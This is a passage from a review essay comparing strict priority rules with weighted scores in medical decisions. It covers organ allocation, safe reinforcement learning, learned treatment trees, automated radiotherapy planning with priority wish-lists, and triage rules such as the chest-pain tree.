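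The fitted model is less strict than that. When benefit strongly favours the other patient, the model gives the needier patient only slightly better than even odds at a difference of 65 days in need, and 87% at 200 days. The first score also puts a small weight on benefit, so ten extra years of life count as much as about 26 days of need. This raises the difference at which need outweighs benefit from about 64 days to 90.

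The order is plausible because it matches how the American system works. The system offers livers to patients according to a score for how sick they are, and clinicians can then decline an offer and wait for a liver that would benefit their patient more. LORI therefore recovered a priority that was already in the rules, which is a reasonable check on the method but no reason to think the rules are right. The British policy uses estimated benefit, so the same analysis there could well put benefit first.

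Choices also may not reveal whether a priority is strict. A weighted sum with very unequal weights makes the same choices as a lexicographic rule unless one option is slightly better on the first criterion and the other is far better on the second. If clinicians rarely face such choices, the data can't distinguish the two rules, even though these are the cases where it matters which rule a system follows.

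Data on the lower priorities are even scarcer. If one pair in ten ties on each criterion, only one pair in a hundred reaches the third. Hüyük and colleagues take this as a reason to fit only a few criteria, since adding more hardly improves accuracy. That is sensible for prediction, but a criterion that rarely decides between options may still be important to the patients whose treatment depends on it.

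### Optimising treatment under a fixed order

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions over time, either by trial and error or from records of past decisions. It produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The usual aim is to maximize total reward, such as survival time over a course of treatment.

A lexicographic policy puts safety first. The program finds the policies with the lowest risk and looks for the highest reward only among those. Two more common designs are a penalty, which subtracts points from the reward for each unit of risk, and a constraint, which allows any policy whose risk stays within a fixed budget. These invented policies show the difference:

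| | Risk of severe harm | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.0% | 50 |
| Policy B | 1.5% | 70 |
| Policy C | 4.0% | 90 |

The lexicographic rule picks A. A constraint with a budget of 2% picks B, because reducing risk further doesn't count once a policy is within budget. A penalty below 8 points per percentage point of risk picks C, one between 8 and 40 picks B, and a higher one picks A. But no single penalty is large enough to match the lexicographic rule on every list of policies. If this list also had a policy with a risk of 1.1% and a benefit of 60, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to pick A.

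A constraint with a budget of zero gives the same result as the lexicographic rule when some policy is completely safe. In medicine, often no policy is, and then the constraint rules out every policy while the lexicographic rule still picks the safest.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out which preferences justify a lexicographic policy. It keeps the axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence but drops continuity, which strict priorities violate. It adds an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble that avoids it.

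Safety First only rules out giving up complete safety, but combined with independence it requires minimising the risk of disaster even when no treatment is completely safe. Suppose one treatment has a 10% risk of the disaster and another has 11%. By independence, we can cancel the 10% they share. This leaves a choice between a completely safe treatment and one with a risk of 1 in 90, and under Safety First we must choose the safe one, however much better the other treatment's good outcomes are. The same argument works for 10% and 10.001%.

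For treatment that unfolds over time, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness, which says that past events don't affect how a person ranks possible futures. Their main theorem says that preferences satisfy this axiom, along with completeness, transitivity and independence, if and only if the value of an event e followed by a future τ has the form

u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here u and r are lists that the chooser compares lexicographically, with one entry per priority. Γ is a table of multipliers in which a higher priority can affect the value of a lower one, but not the reverse. With a single number instead of a list, this is the ordinary formula for discounted reward.

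With a single disaster, the list contains the negated probability of disaster, followed by the reward, which counts only if the disaster never happens. A fatal bleed after ten good years is then as bad as one tomorrow. Death is therefore a poor choice for the disaster, because every patient eventually dies. The approach suits an event that a patient could avoid altogether, or one that counts only within a fixed period.

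Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, in a finite problem, there is a fixed policy that is best from every starting point and makes no random choices. Constrained problems lack this property. For example, drug X might never cause a certain harm, while drug Y works better but causes it in 10% of patients. If the limit on that harm is 5%, the best constrained policy gives Y to a randomly chosen half of the patients. The best policy can also depend on who else is being treated, because the limit applies to the average across patients.

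However, the proof requires at least a slight discount on the future for every priority. The single-disaster model doesn't discount the risk of disaster, so the result as stated doesn't cover it. The paper is purely theoretical and acknowledges that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from existing records, so it never has to try dangerous actions. It first trains a policy to reduce a measure of harm, such as the number of crashes. It then adjusts the same policy to increase reward, with a penalty that grows whenever the harm exceeds a set limit. In both phases, it keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the records, because they contain little information about other behaviour. A second version handles several measures of harm in order of priority.

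Despite its name, LexiSafe doesn't follow a strict priority order. Its second phase accepts any policy within the safety budget, so in the earlier table it would aim for policy B. This shows in the results from Yang and colleagues, who tested it on 12 simulated robot and vehicle tasks from the Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym collections. The table gives the average results for LexiSafe and two rival methods. A cost below 1 counts as safe.

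| | Reward, Safety Gymnasium | Cost, Safety Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym | Cost, Bullet Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

All three methods stayed within budget on every task. LexiSafe had the highest average reward but also the highest cost. A strict safety-first rule would rank FISOR first and LexiSafe last.

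The researchers also tested the version of LexiSafe that handles several costs in a driving simulator, first ranking crashes above speeding and then the reverse. It met both limits under either order. An alternative that subtracted fixed penalties from the reward failed even when a crash counted 5,000 times as much as speeding. This is some evidence against fixed penalties, but LexiSafe also adjusts its penalties during training, so its advantage may come more from that adjustment than from the ranking.

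None of LexiSafe's tests was clinical. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviews how far even policies trained on patient data are from routine use. The ladder has six rungs:

1. Formulation: the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense.
2. Identification: past records can support the comparison.
3. Estimation: the policy appears to improve outcomes in those records.
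4. Stress testing: it still works under plausible changes and in subgroups.
5. Prospective study: it helps when clinicians use it.
6. Lifecycle: it continues to help after deployment.

Most of the research is retrospective, according to Zhao, and papers on acute care typically use data from one or two intensive-care databases. A policy's high estimated reward in such a database doesn't show that patients would do better under it. The sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture, and the policy may favour rare actions for which there is little data.

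Putting safety first could make this problem worse. Suppose doctors mainly give a drug that raises blood pressure to patients who are close to death. If the data don't show how sick those patients were, a model may wrongly estimate that the drug increases the risk of death. A weighted score could still favor the drug if its other estimated benefits were large enough, but a lexicographic policy would withhold it however large they were. Bias in the estimates for a criterion therefore matters more when a rule gives that criterion more weight.

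Zhao supports one non-compensatory element. Systems for high-stakes care should not represent a hard clinical exclusion only as a large negative reward, because other rewards can outweigh it. Zhao also warns that a limit on average cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and suggests limits on individual actions. For example, a rule can block penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy, and this rule does not have to be found by reinforcement learning.

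### Learning short rules

A short rule is easier to check than a trained policy because a clinician can read all of it. In *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, Ek and Zachariah (2025) learn fast-and-frugal trees for deciding whom to treat. The researchers want as few patients as possible to have a bad outcome, but also cap the treatment risk, which is the share of treated patients who get no benefit. These patients suffer side effects for nothing, and the researchers don't want gains for other patients to compensate for that.

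In their main example, patients are between 30 and 80 years old. Without treatment, 80% have a bad outcome at any age. With treatment, the share rises steadily from 0% at age 30 to 50% at age 80. Treatment improves everyone's chances, and if everyone is treated, 25% of patients have a bad outcome. If the cap on treatment risk is 10%, the best rule treats only patients under 50. Exactly 10% of treated patients then have a bad outcome, but 52% of all patients do.

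Such a large sacrifice to meet a cap would make sense only if the side effects were very serious. The cap also applies to the average, so one patient's lower risk can still offset another's higher risk. A patient just under 50 has a 20% chance of getting no benefit, twice the cap, and qualifies only because younger patients bring the average down. Ek and Zachariah recognise that an average can hide large differences between groups and suggest applying the cap to each group separately.

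To learn such a tree, the method splits the data in two and uses one part to grow a series of trees, each under a different provisional cap. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on each tree's treatment risk, then picks the tree with the best outcomes among those whose bounds are low enough. Under the method's assumptions, the chosen tree has at least a 90% chance of staying under the real cap.

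The guarantee can also allow for unrecorded reasons why doctors treated some patients and not others. The user sets a number Γ, and the guarantee holds if the true odds of treatment are within a factor of Γ of the estimated odds. In a simulation where the odds were off by a factor of 2, the trees exceeded the cap too often with Γ set to 1 but not with Γ set to 2. The higher setting also left more patients with bad outcomes. No data can show what Γ should be, although leaving out a known variable and measuring the effect gives a rough idea.

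The main test on real data used an education trial rather than a medical one. The trial, in Tennessee, randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes, and the analysis included 4,218 of them. A bad outcome was a test score at or below the median. The method assigned no pupils to small classes when the cap was low and all of them when it was high. At caps of 35% and 40%, it produced two-question trees that assigned some of the pupils to small classes.

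In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to write the rule as a short computer program. The model starts from two tables, one with statistics on how each variable relates to the outcome in the training data, and one with the model's own medical knowledge about each variable, including suggested cutoffs. It writes a first program, then revises it in small steps. At each step, it receives examples that the current program gets wrong, including cases that the previous version got right. The finished program runs without the language model, so the same patient data always give the same answer.

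The program can be branching, like a decision tree, or additive, like a points score with a threshold. Additive programs are usually compensatory, while a branching program is non-compensatory wherever a single answer determines the prediction. But a branching program can still be compensatory, because any points system based on yes/no questions can be written as one.

The framework uses a lexicographic rule to choose between programs. It keeps every working version and compares their performance on a validation set, starting with the most important measure. Without a tolerance, this rule has the same weakness as a strict rule for choosing drugs. If accuracy comes first, a version that gets 801 of 1,000 validation cases right beats one that gets 800, even if it misses far more sick patients.

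In one example, the first program correctly identified about 95% of positive cases but only about 15% of negative ones. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of those two figures, was 55%, barely better than guessing. Later revisions corrected most of the imbalance, and the framework chose the tenth version. The paper describes the method as never showing validation results to the language model, but it attributes the revisions in this example to validation feedback. If that feedback was used, the validation scores used to choose the final version would be too optimistic, though scores on the separate test set would not be affected.

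Xu and colleagues tested the method on depression in UK Biobank, a large research cohort, and on a private database of critical-care patients. They compared it with ten other methods, including logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks and rule lists, on training sets of 10 to 3,000 patients. They report that it performed comparably to the best methods overall, with the clearest advantage when there were few training cases or one outcome was much rarer than the other. This is plausible, since a model that already encodes some medical knowledge should require less data to find a sensible cutoff.

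Xu and colleagues also simulated a change in how hospitals assess sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The method learned a program from 1,000 patients under the old criteria, then had to revise it for the new criteria using only 40 patients. They reported that starting from the old program helped. A hospital could use the same approach to update a rule when a test is replaced, and its staff could see which lines had changed.

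*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) builds priority into the structure of a decision tree. It extends the falling rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the estimated risk falls from each rule to the next, so patients at the highest risk get an answer after the fewest questions. A falling tree also allows branches. Wherever one answer ends the questioning and the other continues it, the group that stops must have at least as high a risk as every group further down the branch that continues.

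Their algorithm, GRAVITree, finds all the falling trees whose performance is close to the best possible, so clinicians can choose one whose questions make sense to them. It adds a branching penalty to each tree's error rate, and a large enough penalty turns every tree into a list. Babbar and colleagues compared trees with lists on 21 datasets. Trees had a lower error rate on 18 of them, but trees and lists each missed fewer positive cases on 10. The table shows the results for two medical datasets.

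| | Error rate | Positive cases missed | Average questions per positive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, falling tree | 19.0% | 18.6% | 3.5 |
| Heart disease, falling list | 27.2% | 26.3% | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer, falling tree | 7.0% | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| Breast cancer, falling list | 8.1% | 22.1% | 2.9 |

For heart disease, the list is nearly twice as fast but makes considerably more errors. For breast cancer, the list saves almost no questions and misses about three times as many cancers, so there is little reason to use it.

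Babbar and colleagues also compared falling trees with ordinary sparse trees, which have few end points but don't have to put high-risk groups first. On the heart data, falling trees had a higher error rate (22.3% vs. 20.3%) but missed fewer positive cases (19.8% vs. 23.7%). They also needed fewer questions for positive cases. The difference in overall accuracy is probably too small to matter, because the falling trees' own error rate differed by more than that between the two comparisons.

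A falling tree is non-compensatory in a useful sense, because once an answer has put a patient in a high-risk group, no later answer can take the patient out. But like take-the-best, it orders its questions by how well they predict the outcome, and that order doesn't determine whether missing a case is worse than treating someone needlessly. GRAVITree weights the two errors equally when it chooses a tree, so a hospital that considers missed cases worse would have to change the weighting before using the tree.

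## What does radiotherapy planning show about priority lists in clinical use?

Some radiotherapy departments already treat patients with plans from a lexicographic program, which follows a priority order written by the department's own staff. Researchers have tested most learned priority rules only on simulations or old records.

A radiotherapy machine sends beams into the body from many directions, and a treatment plan sets the shape and strength of each. The beams cross healthy tissue on the way to the tumour, so every plan also irradiates nearby organs. At one Italian hospital, patients with cervical cancer usually receive 50 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) over 25 sessions. The target includes a 7 mm margin in case the tumour has moved since the scan, and can overlap the rectum, bladder and bowel. No plan can give the whole target its full dose and spare those organs completely.

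Planners have traditionally solved this problem by trial and error. They set goals in an optimisation program, look at the result, change the settings and run it again. The quality of the plan depends partly on the planner's skill and the time available.

### One goal at a time

Erasmus-iCycle, a program from the Erasmus MC Cancer Institute in Rotterdam, replaces trial and error in radiotherapy planning with a wish-list of hard constraints followed by treatment goals in priority order. The same list applies to all patients with the same type of cancer. The Swedish equipment maker Elekta has built its own version, mCycle.

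van Haveren, Ogryczak and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and fuzzy multi-objective radiotherapy treatment plan generation for head and neck*, describe how Erasmus-iCycle works. Let x be the beam intensities, and let each f measure one goal, with lower values better. The program first minimises f₁(x) among the plans that satisfy every hard constraint. It then turns the result into a new constraint:

f₁(x) ≤ b₁, if some plan reaches the goal b₁

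f₁(x) ≤ 1.03 × the lowest achievable value, if none does

Next it minimises f₂(x) under the longer set of constraints, and so on down the list. In a second pass through the list, it improves each goal as far as it can. The final plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning that improving it on any goal would make it worse on another.

One goal for head and neck cancer is a mean dose of at most 39 Gy to the parotid glands, which produce saliva. If a plan can reach 39 Gy, the program moves on to other organs, even if 25 Gy is possible. If a gland overlaps the target and cannot receive less than 44 Gy, the program sets the new constraint at 45.3 Gy, 3% above the best achievable value, to leave some room for lower-priority goals.

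Some goals also have a "sufficient" value, beyond which the program makes no effort to improve them. This matters most for the first goal, target coverage. In the head and neck list, the prescribed dose is 46 Gy, and the measure of coverage is the average of

exp(−0.82 × (d − 46))

over all the small volumes that make up the target, where d is the dose to each in Gy. A dose of exactly 46 Gy everywhere gives a value of 1, and every extra gray lowers it. Minimising it fully would push the whole target up to the hard limit of 48.3 Gy. All the later goals would then have to preserve that dose, which would leave little freedom to spare the organs next to the target. The list therefore sets 0.4 as sufficient, which corresponds to a uniform dose of about 47.1 Gy.

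### A wish-list for cervical cancer

*Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality* (Caricato, Trivellato and colleagues, 2023) presents two wish-lists for mCycle. The first aimed to reproduce the hospital's manual plans, and the second to spare the organs more. Both begin with hard constraints. At most 195 cm³ of the bowel region may receive 45 Gy, no point in the body may receive more than about 53.5 Gy, and the dose must fall off at set distances from the target. The goals come next and are simplified here. The femoral heads mentioned in them are the tops of the thigh bones.

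| Priority | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 Gy to 99% of the target | 47.5 Gy to 95% of the target and 50 Gy to half of it |
| 2 | Less of the rectum and bladder above 40 Gy | Same, with a looser goal for the bladder |
| 3 | Lower high doses to the rectum, bowel and bladder | Same |
| 4 | Less bowel above 45 Gy, lower high doses to the femoral heads | Same |
| 5 | A dose that fits the shape of the target | Same |
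| 6 | Mean dose to the femoral heads below 30 Gy | Mean dose to the rectum below 30 Gy |
| 7 | Mean dose to the rectum below 30 Gy | Mean dose to the bladder below 35 Gy |
| 8 | Mean dose to the bladder below 35 Gy | Mean dose to the femoral heads below 30 Gy |
| 9 | – | 47.5 Gy to 99% of the target |

The rectum appears at three levels in each list, so the program protects it a little, optimizes for other organs, and later reduces the rectal dose further. The bowel goal at priority 4 is to keep the share of the bowel receiving more than 45 Gy below 14%, with a sufficient value of 7%. mCycle aims for the 14% goal on the first pass. On the second, it continues lowering the share until it reaches 7%.

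Trivellato, Caricato and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive dosimetric and clinical evaluation of lexicographic optimization-based planning for cervical cancer*, explain how to write a priority list. Anything that would make a doctor reject the plan becomes a hard constraint. Minimum target coverage is usually the first goal, followed by goals for the organs in the oncologist's order of importance. Any remaining freedom can be used for a second round of goals for the same organs or the target. The physicists then test the list on a few patients and adjust its goals and their order until the plans meet the hospital's protocol.

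### What the second list changed

Caricato and colleagues applied both lists to 24 patients whom the hospital had already treated with manual plans. They tuned the lists on four patients and tested them on the other 20. Tuning took five working days for the first list and three for the second. Staff still adjusted 30% of the plans from the first list and 35% from the second by hand, mostly by rescaling the whole dose. Elekta employees were among the authors. The table gives medians for the 20 test patients, except in the last row. Target coverage is the share of the target that receives at least 95% of the prescribed dose.

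| | Manual | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target coverage | 98.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Dose that half the rectum receives or exceeds (D50%) | 41.7 Gy | 40.3 Gy | 32.6 Gy |
| Same for the bladder | 42.0 Gy | 41.6 Gy | 38.8 Gy |
| Bowel above 45 Gy | 179 cm³ | 188 cm³ | 180 cm³ |
| Ranked first by oncologists | 10% | 15% | 75% |

Two oncologists ranked the three plans for each patient, two automated and one manual, without knowing which method had produced them. An automated plan came first in 90% of the rankings, compared with the 67% expected if the rankings were random.

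The preference was almost entirely for the second list. The published ranks imply that plans from the first list beat the manual plans only about half the time. Trivellato and colleagues had earlier found that oncologists chose the first list's plans more than 75% of the time when the manual plan was the only alternative. The difference suggests that such preferences are not very stable. The two oncologists in the later study also agreed only moderately (kappa 0.45).

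Compared with the manual plans, the second list lowered the median rectum dose by 9.1 Gy and median coverage by 1.1 percentage points. The looser coverage goal is a more likely cause than the new order of the goals, because it left more freedom to spare every organ. The new order probably explains little of the difference. It placed the femoral heads below the rectum and bladder, so if it had been the main cause, the femoral heads should have received more radiation than with the first list, but their mean doses were slightly lower.

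The hospital's protocol sets the preferred level of coverage at above 97% and the acceptable level at above 95%. The oncologists therefore often chose a plan with slightly less coverage but a much lower rectum dose. A strict priority for coverage would forbid that trade-off, but the second list allowed it because the team had lowered the coverage goal.

The hard constraint on the bowel also reduced coverage. In two patients with unfavourable anatomy, the manual planners had exceeded the limit, with up to 414 cm³ of bowel above 45 Gy. The automated plans stayed much closer to the limit, at 215 cm³ or less, but coverage fell to about 89% in the worst case. The oncologists discussed two cases in which the automated plans had given up a lot of coverage to spare the bowel, and said they would make the same choices in practice.

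Caricato and colleagues also calculated a weighted quality score for each plan, and the first list scored slightly better than the second. They suggest updating the score's weights, which reflect what manual plans can achieve. This is plausible, but it assumes that the oncologists were right and the score was wrong, and neither the oncologists' judgement nor the score measures how patients would fare.

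### Evidence from clinics

Voet, Dirkx and colleagues (2013), in *Toward fully automated multicriterial plan generation*, tested Erasmus-iCycle prospectively on 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Staff made a manual plan as usual, without knowing whether there would be an automated one. The treating physician then saw both plans and chose to use the automated one in 32 of 33 comparisons. Target coverage improved in 15 of the 20 patients, and the mean dose to the mouth fell by 2.8 Gy on average.

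This is stronger evidence than a retrospective ranking, because the physician's choice determined the patient's treatment. But the researchers had developed the program themselves, and they calculated side effects from the dose instead of observing them. The calculated risk of damage fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points for the parotid glands and 6.5 percentage points for the submandibular glands, which also produce saliva.

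Lung cancer was harder to plan automatically. *Fully automated VMAT treatment planning for advanced-stage NSCLC patients* (Della Gala, Dirkx and colleagues, 2017) compared automated plans with the manual plans that 41 patients had received. Two physicians judged 35 of the automated plans acceptable, and a planner could repair each of the other six in under 10 minutes. On average, the acceptable automated plans lowered the mean dose to the oesophagus by 3.6 Gy and to the lungs by 0.9 Gy.

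Some of that gain may come from a beam delivery technique that the manual plans did not use. In a fairer test on 10 of the patients, an expert made new manual plans with that technique and no time limit. A radiation oncologist rated the automated plans as equivalent or better, although most of the differences in dose were not statistically significant. Since March 2016, the hospital has used the system for all patients with advanced lung cancer whom it aims to cure.

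Elekta has since released mCycle as ElektaONE AutoPlanning. In *Proof of concept of fully automated adaptive workflow for head and neck*, Muti, Felisi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 20 patients and reported that it cut planning time from two hours to 10 minutes. A physician who did not know which plans were automated found all the plans acceptable and preferred the automated one for 13 of the 20 patients. Choosing at random would give a result at least that high about 13% of the time. The physician scored the automated plans slightly higher for sparing organs and slightly lower for target coverage. One author worked for Elekta.

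A fast program could also make a new plan each day as the patient's anatomy changes. Muti and colleagues tried this on past scans of two patients, and each new plan took about 14 minutes. The new plans restored target coverage where repositioning the original plan did not.

Researchers also use wish-lists to compare treatment techniques, since giving every technique the same list prevents planners from favouring one. Kong, Huiskes and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Planning for Bias-Free Validation of Discrete Proton Arc Therapy*, did this for proton therapy in 10 patients with throat cancer. Using 36 beam directions instead of the usual six reduced the model-predicted combined risk of moderate dry mouth and swallowing problems by 4.7 percentage points.

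None of these studies followed patients to see whether automated planning led to fewer side effects or better tumour control. A lower dose to a healthy organ is very likely to help if the target dose stays the same. When target coverage also falls, as it did with the second cervical list, the net effect on patients is uncertain.

### Rival ways to automate planning

One alternative is to generate many efficient plans and let a person move between them. This shows how each trade-off would affect the individual patient, but it takes time and trained staff. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool for prostate only*, automate the choice by picking the plan that gives every goal equal emphasis. The target dose has hard limits, but otherwise a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. Four planners reviewed plans for 10 past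 prostate patients and rated 82.5% of the plans acceptable. Staff then used the tool for 41 new patients and needed a median of 10 minutes to refine each plan. Equal emphasis avoids having to agree on a priority order, but it is still a choice of weights that a hospital would have to defend.

Another approach is to train a model on past plans to predict what doses are achievable for a new patient's anatomy. An optimiser then aims for those doses. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* describes a system of this kind for head and neck cancer, in which a planner reviews the beams and goals before the optimisation starts. Huang and colleagues point out that such models need large, carefully selected datasets, can fail on unfamiliar anatomy, and often need retraining when guidelines change. A wish-list needs few example plans or none, according to *Enhancing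 Radiotherapy for Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients with iCE*. It is also easier to change, as the three days of work on the second cervical list show. A model trained on past plans would tend to reproduce the rectum doses that planners used to accept.

Language models are the newest option. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A virtual physicist framework integrating dose prediction and large language models*, start from a prediction of achievable doses and let a language model adjust the goals and weights for up to 20 rounds. A separate program blocks any change that breaks fixed rules, such as raising an organ's dose goal above its safety limit. In 10 test patients with cervical cancer, the plans gave lower doses to the rectum, bladder and femoral heads than the manual plans, with similar target doses. The manual plans came from a different planning system with a different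 dose calculation, so the language model may not account for all of the improvement. The fixed rules seem necessary, because hallucinations kept one of three language models from producing acceptable plans in an earlier study that Zhu and colleagues cite.

*A rule‐based, feedback‐driven framework for fully automated prostate VMAT planning* (Sangster, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that uses rules alone. The program starts with loose limits on the organs and tightens them over a first series of optimisation runs. It then repeatedly finds the organ limit that most restricts target coverage and relaxes it, until coverage is adequate. In effect, coverage takes priority over the working limits on the organs, whereas in the cervical lists the bowel limit takes priority over coverage. All 50 prostate plans met the hospital's criteria, and they took an average of 39 minutes,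 compared with an estimated two hours by hand.

These studies mostly compare automated plans with manual ones. They show that several methods can match or beat ordinary practice, but not that a priority list is better than the other methods.

### Why priorities suit this task

A radiotherapy plan has around 10,000 adjustable beam elements, so a huge number of different plans can reach the same coverage goal, and the lower priorities affect which one is chosen. By contrast, when a strict priority rule is used to choose among a few drugs, the first criterion usually decides the choice.

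The consequences of a plan are also unusually predictable. Physics gives a good estimate of the dose to each part of the body, and the goals are in units that a machine can check. By contrast, nobody can say in advance whether a drug will harm a particular patient's liver. When Caricato and colleagues delivered their plans to a test object, about 97% of the measurements agreed with the calculated dose within the hospital's limits.

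A hard constraint can still fail if the calculation behind it is inaccurate. The lung wish-list capped the mean lung dose at 19 Gy, 1 Gy below the hospital's limit, yet four of the final plans exceeded the hospital's lung limits. Della Gala and colleagues attribute this to Erasmus-iCycle's simplified dose calculation, which can produce plans that the treatment machine cannot accurately reproduce. Physicians caught these failures because they review every plan before treatment. A system that acted without this review would need a larger safety margin.

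Wish-lists also work because they are less strict than they look. Clinicians judge the plans as a whole, and physicists change the list until it produces the balance the clinicians want, so the goals themselves come to contain the trade-offs. In the head and neck list, the parotid glands have goals of 39, 30, 20 and 10 Gy at four different priorities, with the mouth ranked in between. This prevents the program from sparing the glands by giving the mouth a very high dose. The coverage measure also contains a trade-off, because a small volume 2.3 Gy below the prescribed dose can be offset by about 6.6 volumes of the same size 2.3 Gy above it.

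The success of wish-lists therefore shows that a priority order can reproduce clinicians' trade-offs for a group of similar patients, but not that clinicians rank the organs strictly. A list that gives the right balance for most patients can give the wrong one for a patient with unusual anatomy. Suppose the best plan under a strict order gives one gland 20 Gy and another 40 Gy, and a second plan gives them 21 and 25 Gy. The 3% tolerance allows only 20.6 Gy for the first gland, so the program rejects the second plan, although most doctors would surely prefer it.

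van Haveren and colleagues developed a "fuzzy" method to deal with such cases. It considers all the goals together and accepts a small loss on a high priority in return for a large gain on a lower one, so it is partly compensatory. They compared it with the strict method in 15 patients with head and neck cancer. Most differences were small, but in one case the fuzzy method reduced the modelled risk of damage to a salivary gland by 12.9 percentage points. It also cut the average computing time from 209 minutes to under 10, because it needs one optimisation instead of about 28. In an earlier comparison of 30 patients with prostate cancer, where the trade-offs are simpler, the two methods gave almost identical plans.

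## Do short sequential rules match scores in diagnosis and triage?

In radiotherapy planning, a computer applies the priority list, but a nurse or doctor deciding where to send a patient may have to apply a rule from memory in a few minutes. Supporters of short non-compensatory rules argue that clinicians already reason this way, though there is little evidence for it. They also argue that the rules are about as accurate as scores, but the evidence for this depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

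### Do clinicians reason this way?

Some clinical rules have this form. Emergency crews can sort the victims of a mass-casualty incident with a procedure called "simple triage and rapid treatment", in which they first check whether each person can walk. They class anyone who can walk as not needing urgent help and ask further questions only about the others. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, note that this is a fast-and-frugal tree, although nobody called it that in the 1980s, and that the New York City Fire Department used it on the morning of the September 11 attacks. But a written protocol shows how an organisation wants its staff to decide, and is little evidence of how doctors decide without one.

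Dhami and Harries (2001) found that a short non-compensatory rule fitted doctors' prescribing decisions about as well as a regression model did.

Such a tie is hard to interpret because a regression with very unequal weights can produce the same choices as a short rule. For example, a doctor who weighs every factor before prescribing a statin but cares mostly about cholesterol will look like they are following a one-question rule. To tell the two models apart, researchers need either patients for whom the models predict different choices or a record of what information the doctor looks up and in what order.

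A hospital study in Nottingham comes closer to such a test. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined 765 admissions to respiratory care, where nurses add up points for abnormal vital signs. At the same total score, clinicians called for an urgent review more often when one sign was extreme than when several were mildly abnormal. The total can't explain that difference, but the clinicians may have been following official guidance to respond to a single extreme sign. They may also have been adding up the signs in their heads and giving extreme values more weight than the score does.

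### The chest-pain tree

The best-known short rule in medicine is the chest-pain tree. It comes from *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997), a paper mainly about the failed trial of a different tool.

The trial took place at a 100-bed rural hospital, where doctors training in family medicine decided whether to send patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit or to a regular bed with a heart monitor. In 1984 and 1985 they sent 97 of 108 patients (90%) to coronary care, although only 24 (22%) had had a heart attack. Green and Mehr hoped to improve on this with the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a logistic regression that turns seven yes/no findings into a probability of acute ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle). For a year from July 1988, they gave the doctors pocket cards listing the probabilities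 and took the cards away on alternate weeks.

The cards made no difference. The doctors sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to coronary care in weeks with the cards and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without them. Both figures were far below 90%, but the rate had already fallen to 56% in the six months before the trial. The likely cause of the fall was a departmental conference in November 1987, where Green had described the instrument. When interviewed later, the doctors couldn't remember the probabilities but could list the findings behind them. Green and Mehr suggest that the doctors had learned which findings to look for and were combining them in some simple way. In the editorial *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) also credits the months of informal feedback that followed the conference.

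Green and Mehr present the tree only in their discussion, to show that a simple method could have produced such good decisions. It sends a patient to coronary care if the electrocardiogram shows ST segment changes, or if chest pain is the main complaint and at least one other factor is present. They also tried a tally, which sends a patient there if more than two of the seven findings are present. On a graph of sensitivity against specificity, both rules did about as well as the instrument and the doctors.

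The whole study had 292 patients, 59 of whom had heart attacks. Green and Mehr did not test the tree on new patients, and they do not report that anyone used it on the ward. Later accounts make stronger claims. *The power of simplicity* (Raab and Gigerenzer, 2015) says that the researchers replaced the instrument with the tree, and that doctors still use it. It cites a different publication for the continued use, so the hospital may have adopted the tree later. It also says that the tree produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the instrument or the doctors, but the 1997 paper reports a tie. Raab and Gigerenzer contrast the tree's three questions with a chart of some 50 probabilities, although a doctor needs only seven findings to look up the right probability.

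The tally's success weakens this study as evidence for sequential rules, because a tally is compensatory. The study supports counting the right findings just as much as asking about them in order. It also can't show which method the doctors used, since the tree, the tally and the regression were all about as accurate as the doctors. Applying the three methods to invented cases shows that they give different results for some patients. The last column gives the instrument's probability of ischaemia.

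| Findings | Tree | Tally | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST segment raised or lowered, nothing else | Coronary care | Regular bed | 17% |
| Chest pain as the main complaint, nothing else | Regular bed | Regular bed | 19% |
| Earlier heart attack, nitroglycerin use and a T wave change, but no chest pain | Regular bed | Coronary care | 25% |

No cut-off on the instrument could reproduce the tree's decisions, because the tree admits the patient at 17% risk but not the two at higher risk. The doctors' choices for patients like these would help show how they decided, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

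There is better evidence that a short rule can help in practice. One emergency department adopted a rule that sorts patients into four risk groups using the electrocardiogram and three other clinical findings. According to *Decision rule improves cardiac triage*, a newsletter report, doctors then sent 36% of patients without major complications to an observation unit or unmonitored ward, up from 21%. They sent 33 of 35 patients with major complications to a coronary care or monitored bed, compared with 8 of 9 before the rule. Nine patients are too few to show that safety stayed the same.

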